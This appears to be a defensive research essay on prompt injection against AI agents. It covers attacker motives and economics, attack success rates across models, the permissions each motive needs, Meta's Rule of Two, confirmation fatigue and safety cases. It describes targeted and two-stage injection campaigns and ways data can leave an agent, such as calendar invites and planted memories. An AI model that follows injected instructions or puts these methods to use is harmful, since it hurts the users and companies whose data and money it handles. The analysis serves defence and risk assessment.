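As with Opus 4.6, repeated attempts helped less than they would have if their outcomes were independent. After dozens of failures, an attacker may therefore do better to switch targets.

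Repeated attempts succeed less often against newer models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, based on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0% after 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. This comparison stops at 15 attempts, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with a hundred. The attacks may also differ from those in the Opus 4.5 test, so the two sets of figures may not show the exact improvement.

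One benchmark can't settle how safe a model is. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. They may both be right, since Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model but worse than another on coding and computer-use safety tests.

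These differences between models could decide whether a tailored attack pays. The attack in the example, which yields $50,000 if it succeeds, would still have an expected gain of $5,000 with a 20% chance of success, but an expected loss of $4,000 with a 2% chance. Retries on a real victim also risk discovery, unlike retries in a test.

### Sorting the motives

| Motive | Better suited to | Main reason |
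| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion | Mass campaigns | Each biased answer is worth little, and a seller can put the payload on their own site for almost nothing |
| Small payments | Mass campaigns | A $3 charge can't pay for research on one victim |
| Pranks and protests | Mass campaigns | Almost any agent will do, and the author has little reason to spend money |
| Espionage | Chosen targets | Only certain people have the information, and a payload that many people receive is more likely to be exposed |
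| Large transfers | Chosen targets | Few agents can make them, and the request has to look like the victim's normal business |
| Sabotage of a rival | Chosen targets | Harming anyone else brings no benefit |
| Theft of data and credentials | Both | Some stolen goods are useful whoever owned them, while others are valuable because of their owner |

Spies and pranksters also weigh the effort each target takes against what they gain from it, though they don't measure the gain in money. A prankster who gets only slight amusement from each ruined summary won't spend a week studying one company, but an intelligence service might spend months on a single official.

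Theft can motivate both mass campaigns and attacks on chosen targets because stolen goods vary widely in value. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hacked computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At that price, a thief needs many victims. The key for publishing a popular program is worth far more, because whoever holds it can reach everyone who installs the next version.

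### How well the sorting fits observed cases

The web payloads fit the first three rows well. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and reusing text helps attackers run mass campaigns with little effort.

However, the repetition is weaker evidence of widespread campaigns than it seems. Khodayari and colleagues list the ten templates that appear on the most pages, and four of them occur on only one host each, which repeats the same text hundreds of times. Of the 363 templates, 144 occur only once. Together these 144 make up less than 1% of the payloads, and some may be original jokes.

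The sorting also leaves out a common approach between the two, in which an attacker writes for a type of agent rather than a particular victim. In the same study, requests for promotion mostly suit search assistants, while attempts to extract secrets suit customer-support agents, which may have access to a company's internal systems.

The payment cases fit this pattern fairly well. The fake Python library charged any agent $3, while the thief who took at least $150,000 from Grok's wallet targeted two specific bots. The $5,000 PayPal request, which may have been a joke, is an exception because it demanded a large sum from any agent that found it.

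Attackers who want to promote something can benefit from choosing a specific target when one agent acts as a gatekeeper. The scammer who put 24 injection attempts on one page was trying to get past automated advert checkers. A single approval could put the advert in front of thousands of people, so it was worth more effort than biasing one shopping answer. Researchers who hid instructions in their papers also targeted particular readers, because a few reviews can decide whether a conference accepts a paper.

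Attacks on GitHub suggest that credential theft suits both mass campaigns and chosen targets. Some attackers named a project's real agent and tools, while one account posted the same bait in eleven repositories.

The sorting is largely untested for espionage and sabotage of rivals. The hackers who wrote to fewer than ten people, including AI policy experts, chose their targets carefully, as the sorting predicts, but they deceived people rather than injecting prompts into agents. There is no clear case of a company sabotaging a competitor through a payload. Web scans can't supply the missing evidence because they don't cover inboxes.

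### Campaigns that combine both

An attacker can start with a mass campaign and then concentrate on the most promising victims. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this idea to explain why some scam emails tell implausible stories. Sending the emails takes little effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. An implausible story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer spends time only on the most promising victims.

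Agents could select themselves in a similar way. An agent that follows an obvious instruction to contact an outside address reveals that it is easy to fool and has an outbound channel. A thief could therefore set the same traps that website owners do, but to find victims.

Suppose one company in 50 has an agent that can pay out $50,000, but a thief can't tell which companies do. A tailored attack costs $5,000 and works on 30% of the companies that have such an agent. Against a random company, it would succeed 0.6% of the time and lose $4,700 on average. If a $500 mass payload first revealed three companies with suitable agents, the thief could attack all three and expect to make $29,500 in total after costs. An agent that contacts an unknown address may be revealing itself as a suitable target, so its security team should investigate even if no data left with the request.

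None of the web or GitHub studies describes a two-stage campaign of this kind against agents, but hackers have used the approach with ordinary software. In 2017, according to an article on the BreachExchange mailing list, attackers compromised CCleaner, a popular privacy tool, apparently to spy on just 12 technology companies.

The same article shows how a mass method can harm people the attacker didn't care about. The US and UK governments concluded that Russia had released the NotPetya virus to destabilise Ukraine, but the virus also hit the shipping group Maersk and the law firm DLA Piper. A payload meant for one competitor's agent could also harm others if the attacker put it on a page that other agents read.

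In the Cline case, the attack went in the opposite order. The attacker first got one project's publishing key, then used it to reach everyone who installed the new release. A project like this offers a thief both a visible target and a way to reach many users.

Another mixed method, which security specialists call a watering hole, is to poison a page or software package used mainly by one profession. The fake Python documentation, for example, was likely to attract mostly developers and their coding agents.

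A smaller audience can be more profitable. Suppose that only 5,000 agents read such a page, and 1% of them comply. If 20% of those hold keys worth $2,000 each, the thief succeeds ten times and takes $20,000. That is five times what the mass payload in the first example took, from a twentieth of the readings. The thief doesn't have to research any victim, because the page's subject largely determines whose agents read it.

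### Whether AI makes tailoring cheap

Herley's argument depends on targeted attacks taking a lot of effort per victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name might occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would take far more effort than the information was worth. A language model that can search social media and write a convincing message may reduce that effort.

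Tailoring already looks more profitable against agents than it did for spam. In the spam campaign, personalising an email was worthwhile only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost. The mass payload in the first example took $4,000 from 100,000 readings, or 4 cents per reading. If tailoring made it 4.5 times as successful, as in the phishing experiment, each reading would bring in another 14 cents. At $10 per million tokens, a model can write a 1,000-token message for 1 cent. The thief would still have to pay for research, but could spend up to 13 cents per reading on it before tailoring became unprofitable.

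There is also evidence that AI can do part of the work. The automated attacker that Chen and colleagues built rewrote failed payloads, which made them far more successful, and hackers have already used AI models to research large companies.

Even human-written attacks can be cheap once someone has done the research. The injection competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Many participants probably also entered for fun or practice, and the organisers had already told them what the agent was doing and which action to trigger. A real attacker has to find that out, so writing the payload may be a small part of the work.

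AI doesn't remove the other obstacles so easily. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is much easier than turning them into money, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", people who accept a stolen payment and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so a thief who can write a million tailored payloads still needs to recruit mules to move the money.

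Criminals' behaviour also suggests that easier tailoring hasn't yet changed their attacks much. Proofpoint calls the injection tools for sale on criminal forums experimental, and its examples show little sign of research on individual victims. The web payloads look even less personal, though most of that evidence dates from October 2025 and tools have improved since.

The distinction between mass campaigns and chosen targets will probably weaken first where software can both find victims and use what it steals. In public code projects, a program can read the agents' configuration and test a stolen access token. Cryptocurrency wallets are similarly exposed because their balances are often public and transfers need no money mule. Invoice fraud still involves bank accounts and people who may call to check a payment, so selecting victims carefully is likely to remain worthwhile for longer.

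## Which permissions each motive needs to cause serious harm

The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the agent can do once it follows the injected instructions, whether the attacker is targeting one official or any agent that reads them. Operators can't change attackers' motives, but they can decide which permissions to give an agent, such as access to a payment card.

The table below shows which permissions each motive needs to cause serious harm. Here, a harm is serious if, after refunds, backups and corrections, one victim is still at least $1,000 worse off or all victims together are at least $100,000 worse off. Harm without a price, such as exposed medical records, is serious if nobody can undo it and most people would pay $1,000 to avoid it. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they reflect how large a harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects.

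- **Any:** the motive needs this permission to do any harm.
- **Serious:** the motive also needs this permission to do serious harm.
- **Either:** one of the permissions with this mark is enough for serious harm.
- **Instead:** this permission can often replace the others in the row.

| Motive | Read private data | Outbound channel | Write or delete | Run code | Pay | Speak in public | Lasting memory |
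| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of data or credentials | Any | Any | – | Instead | – | – | – |
| Espionage | Any | Any | – | Instead | – | – | Serious |
| Taking money | – | – | – | Instead | Any | – | – |
| Tilted recommendations | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sabotage | – | – | Any | Instead | – | – | – |
| Pranks and protests | – | – | Either | Instead | – | Either | – |

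In most rows, an attacker can cause serious harm with the same permissions that allow minor harm. The severity depends on how far those permissions reach, such as whether the agent can read one invoice or the whole customer database, how much it can spend, and whether the files it deletes have backups.

Espionage has a mark for memory because a spy usually wants a steady supply of information. Without memory, a spy could still do serious damage by obtaining one exceptional document, and a patient spy could keep information coming by sending new payloads.

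The row for tilted recommendations is empty because the agent needs no permissions to give the user a bad answer. A loss of $5 per shopper reaches the $100,000 threshold after 20,000 shoppers, and a single bad medical recommendation could pass the other threshold. Pranks can also do minor harm without any permissions, by spoiling a summary.

The table covers only direct routes. An agent that can't make payments may still be able to change a supplier's bank details in a record that a person later uses to pay an invoice.

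### Rating the payload or the agent

Palo Alto Networks rates payloads on four levels, according to what the attacker seems to want:

| Level | What the attacker wants | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | To spoil or slow down the output, without lasting harm | A request for a flan recipe |
| Medium | To bias a judgement outside financial matters | A request for only positive reviews |
| High | To make money directly, or to spread scams and phishing | A forced purchase |
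| Critical | To damage systems or expose data on a large scale | A command to delete a database |

The company rates intent because defenders can rarely see which attack techniques succeed. Sewani looks at the agent's privileges instead. He considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and an agent a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

The two approaches can give opposite answers:

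| Case | Rating by payload | Rating by agent | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A summariser reads a command to delete a database | Critical | Low | At most a spoiled summary |
| A purchasing agent reads a line that praises one supplier | Medium | High | The company may buy from the wrong supplier |

Suppose the purchasing agent is ordering 500 office chairs, and the planted line leads it to pick chairs that cost $30 more each and are no better. The company loses $15,000. The payload scale rates biased judgements as medium only when no money is at stake, but the planted line alone doesn't show whether the agent reading it is about to spend money.

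Rating the agent works better in both cases, but it can also overstate or understate the harm. The purchasing agent would get the same high rating if it read the request for a flan recipe. A summariser would get a low rating but can still do some harm. Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, lists false information, omitted facts and manipulated decisions among the possible results.

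An operator should rate the agent rather than the payload, because the operator knows what the agent can do but not which payloads it will meet. A researcher who finds a payload on a public page usually doesn't know which agents will read it, and so can rate only the text. Palo Alto Networks notes that the impact grows with the privileges of the system that reads the payload.

### Meta's Rule of Two

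Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for the period until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. It concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A developer applies the rule as follows:

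1. Work out which of the three properties the agent needs for its task.
2. If it needs no more than two in one session, let it work alone.
3. If it needs all three, try to split the task into separate sessions, each of which starts with an empty context (the text the model has in front of it).
4. If that is impossible, have a person approve the agent's actions, or use another reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. Without A (untrusted input), the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, so the attacker's instructions never reach the model. Without B (access to private data), it runs in a test environment with no sensitive data to steal. Without C (unrestricted sending), it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

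An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. It might browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. A payload from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. To prevent sabotage, the developer would also have to stop the agent from changing those systems.

Willison's three conditions for data theft resemble these properties, but property C also covers actions such as deletions and payments. The rule can therefore protect against sabotage and theft of money as well as data theft and espionage.

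Meta's rule doesn't stop biased recommendations. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's response among the less serious outcomes that the rule does not prevent. In another of its examples, a travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so Meta has the user confirm every booking. Confirmation would not stop a hotel from planting text that praises its rooms.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should stay the same when someone adds text that would not change the correct answer, such as self-praise in a research paper. A developer could test this by running the same task with and without the added text. But an agent that passes this test could still accept a false claim that would change the correct answer if it were true, such as an invented discount.

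Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection. He pointed to *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks until they worked. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to stop nearly every attack.

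He also objected to Meta's diagram labelling the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change things only in a place such as an isolated sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

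Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. A company's social media account may contain nothing private, yet a false post from it could do serious harm. On his reading, the account should probably count as sensitive, in which case a bot that reads strangers' posts and replies from it has all three properties.

The security blog mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises practical doubts about Meta's rule. An inbox mixes spam with private mail, so untrusted input (A) is hard to separate from private data (B). Meta suggests that coding agents could filter material by author, but most code changes carry no signature that proves who wrote them. The post also raises the question of whether "changing state" includes changing the agent's own memory.

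The question about memory matters most for espionage. In an attack like GhostWriter, the assistant could save a false address for a colleague in one session, then send a private report there in a later session that contains no outside content. Neither session appears to break the rule. A developer could close this gap by counting a saved memory as a change and treating anything learned from strangers as untrustworthy whenever the agent recalls it.

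### How permissions combine

An agent may be able to do more than its list of tools suggests, especially if one of those tools runs code. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant from three agents. One talked to customers and delegated their requests, one read financial news, and one managed portfolios and could run Python code to draw charts.

The researchers showed how an attacker could use the chart tool to read credential files in a folder it shared with its host computer, or to fetch an access token for the company's cloud account. The token could give the attacker much wider access. The news agent's web reader could also reach a private server on the company's internal network. In most of these scenarios the attacker was the assistant's own user rather than a third party, but an indirect injection that reached the same tools could exploit the same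 weaknesses.

Some agents can extend their own permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents built with OpenClaw that can install software, run any command and edit their own configuration. The owner of such an agent can't assume that its permissions will stay as limited as they are now.

The permissions in the table do not limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, because the thief can use it without the agent. An operator should therefore assume that an agent has every permission provided by any key it can read. The service that accepts the key can help by checking whether each action is authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take.

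Agents can also pass instructions to one another. Customers of Unit 42's investment assistant could talk only to the delegating agent, but they could have it forward a request to another agent by naming that agent. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through a whole network this way, because the agents trust each other.

This creates a problem for the Rule of Two. The news agent reads untrustworthy pages, while the portfolio agent can see private holdings and make trades. Neither has all three properties, but the pair does once the portfolio agent receives a news summary. The operator could use ordinary software to pass on only a 1-to-5 score for how good the news is. A payload could then distort the score but could not carry instructions to the portfolio agent.

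### Confirmation steps as partial permissions

An agent that must ask for confirmation still has the permission and can use it whenever the user says yes. The value of the confirmation step depends on how carefully people read the requests.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed one ordinary permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

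At those rates, users would approve a harmful request 86% of the time on average, and 95% of the time if they had already answered dozens of requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly.

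In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these are probably harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with constant requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read a plan more closely than a technical request because it describes choices they care about. If so, it would be better to ask them for a few meaningful approvals than for many technical ones. But most of the rejections may come from users who wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that people would notice an attack in a plan.

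The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check. With permission checks off, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%, so the check could have prevented very few attacks. OpenAI's own automated review made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

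### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies take a position close to Sewani's, that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

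An agent's privileges can become dangerous over time. In one hypothetical scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

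The agencies recommend several measures that would limit such damage:

- Give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires.
- Use credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges.
- Rate each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it.
- Require human approval for actions such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network, and don't let the agent decide when approval is necessary.

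The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This may help less than it appears to, because agents built on the same model could all fall for the same payload. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit such consensus mechanisms. For high-stakes actions, they suggest adding a human to the approving agents.

The guidance doesn't measure how well these controls work. Its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also somewhat at odds with its description of safeguards for high-stakes ones, although those safeguards would help organisations that ignore the advice.

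The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice to individuals in August, after an incident in which an agent acted in ways its user had not intended. It recommends using agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having a human review their actions. A personal assistant with access to a full mailbox and a payment card goes well beyond that advice.

### One assistant, one permission removed at a time

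A hypothetical assistant can read, send and delete mail, edit a calendar, open any web page, and pay by card through a separate payment tool. It remembers facts between sessions but can't run code. Its browser isn't logged in to any account, and there are no confirmation steps. An attacker with any motive in the first table could cause serious harm through this assistant.

| Permission removed | What stops | What survives | What the user loses |
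| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading mail | Theft of correspondence, and attacks that arrive by email | Payments, tilted recommendations, sabotage, and leaks from the calendar | Summaries, searches and informed replies |
| Sending mail | Leaks by email, and false messages to the user's contacts | Every motive, since data can still leave through the browser | Automatic replies |
| Deleting mail and editing the calendar | Most sabotage | Theft, espionage, payments, tilted recommendations and prank emails | A tidy mailbox and help with appointments |
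| Browsing | Attacks through web pages, and leaks through web requests | Every motive, through email | Research and price comparisons |
| Paying | Direct theft of money | Every other motive, as well as invoice fraud with stolen emails | Purchases the user doesn't have to complete |
| Memory | Planted facts that last between sessions | Every motive, though a spy has to send new payloads | An assistant that knows the user's preferences |

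Removing any one permission stops at most one motive completely. Theft is especially hard to stop because data can leave in several ways. Even without access to email and the browser, the assistant could put private text in a calendar event and invite the attacker as a guest.

Restricting several permissions together works better than removing any one of them. The user could limit emails and invitations to existing contacts, and limit the browser to approved sites. That would block most theft and espionage while still letting the assistant do much of its daily work. The user would lose open web searches and have to approve each new correspondent. An attacker who had taken over a contact's account could still receive data.

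A browser logged in to the user's accounts would restore several of the removed permissions. The assistant could read mail through a webmail page without its mail tool, or buy something from a shop that has the user's card on file. To block an action, the user therefore has to look for every route to it, including those that don't use the obvious tool.

Attackers can still bias the assistant's recommendations in every row of the table. To rule this out, the user would have to stop the assistant from reading strangers' content or stop relying on its advice. It is more practical to limit which decisions the assistant is used for, for example by letting it choose a restaurant but not a pension plan.

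### From the table to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The table can help a developer structure one. For each motive that could cause serious harm, the developer shows that the agent lacks at least one of the permissions the motive needs, or that one of those permissions is too narrow to do serious damage.

For the restricted version of the assistant above, one claim might be that no payload can make it send private data to anyone except existing contacts and approved sites. The developer could support this claim in three steps:

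1. List every tool, every key the agent can read, and every other agent it can instruct.
2. Show that ordinary software enforces the restrictions, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement.
3. Order the model directly to send data to a stranger by every available route, and record whether the software blocks each attempt.

The last step assumes that the model always obeys, so the argument doesn't depend on a low compliance rate. The argument also covers motives that nobody has thought of, because if the data can't reach a stranger, it doesn't matter why the stranger wants it.

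A claim about what attackers want is more fragile, because it can become false without any change to the assistant. For example, a developer might argue that nobody would target a dentist's mailbox because there are richer victims elsewhere, but that argument could fail as soon as a government minister became a patient.

Claims about what an agent's permissions allow can also be wrong. In the EchoLeak demonstration, data left through a Microsoft service on the list of approved domains. The Five Eyes agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". A careful safety case would therefore include attempts to bypass the restrictions, and would expire whenever the agent got a new tool, key or connection. It would also need separate evidence on biased recommendations, such as comparisons of the agent's decisions with and without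 planted praise.

A good argument for including motives anyway is that "safe enough" depends on how likely an attack is, and motives influence how often and how hard attackers try. Suppose two companies have agents that can pay out $10,000 per request. Each agent obeys 0.1% of payloads, and human reviewers approve 86% of the malicious requests. A company that receives 10 payloads a year has an expected annual loss of $86, while one that receives 10,000 has an expected loss of $86,000. If attackers tailored the first company's 10 payloads and raised the compliance rate to 5%, its expected loss would rise to $4,300.

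Attackers' motives can help an operator decide what to protect first. A software project on GitHub, for example, has good reason to start with its access tokens. But attackers' habits can change faster than a company reviews its agents. An agent's permissions also influence motives, because an agent that can pay out $10,000 gives thieves a reason to write payloads for it.
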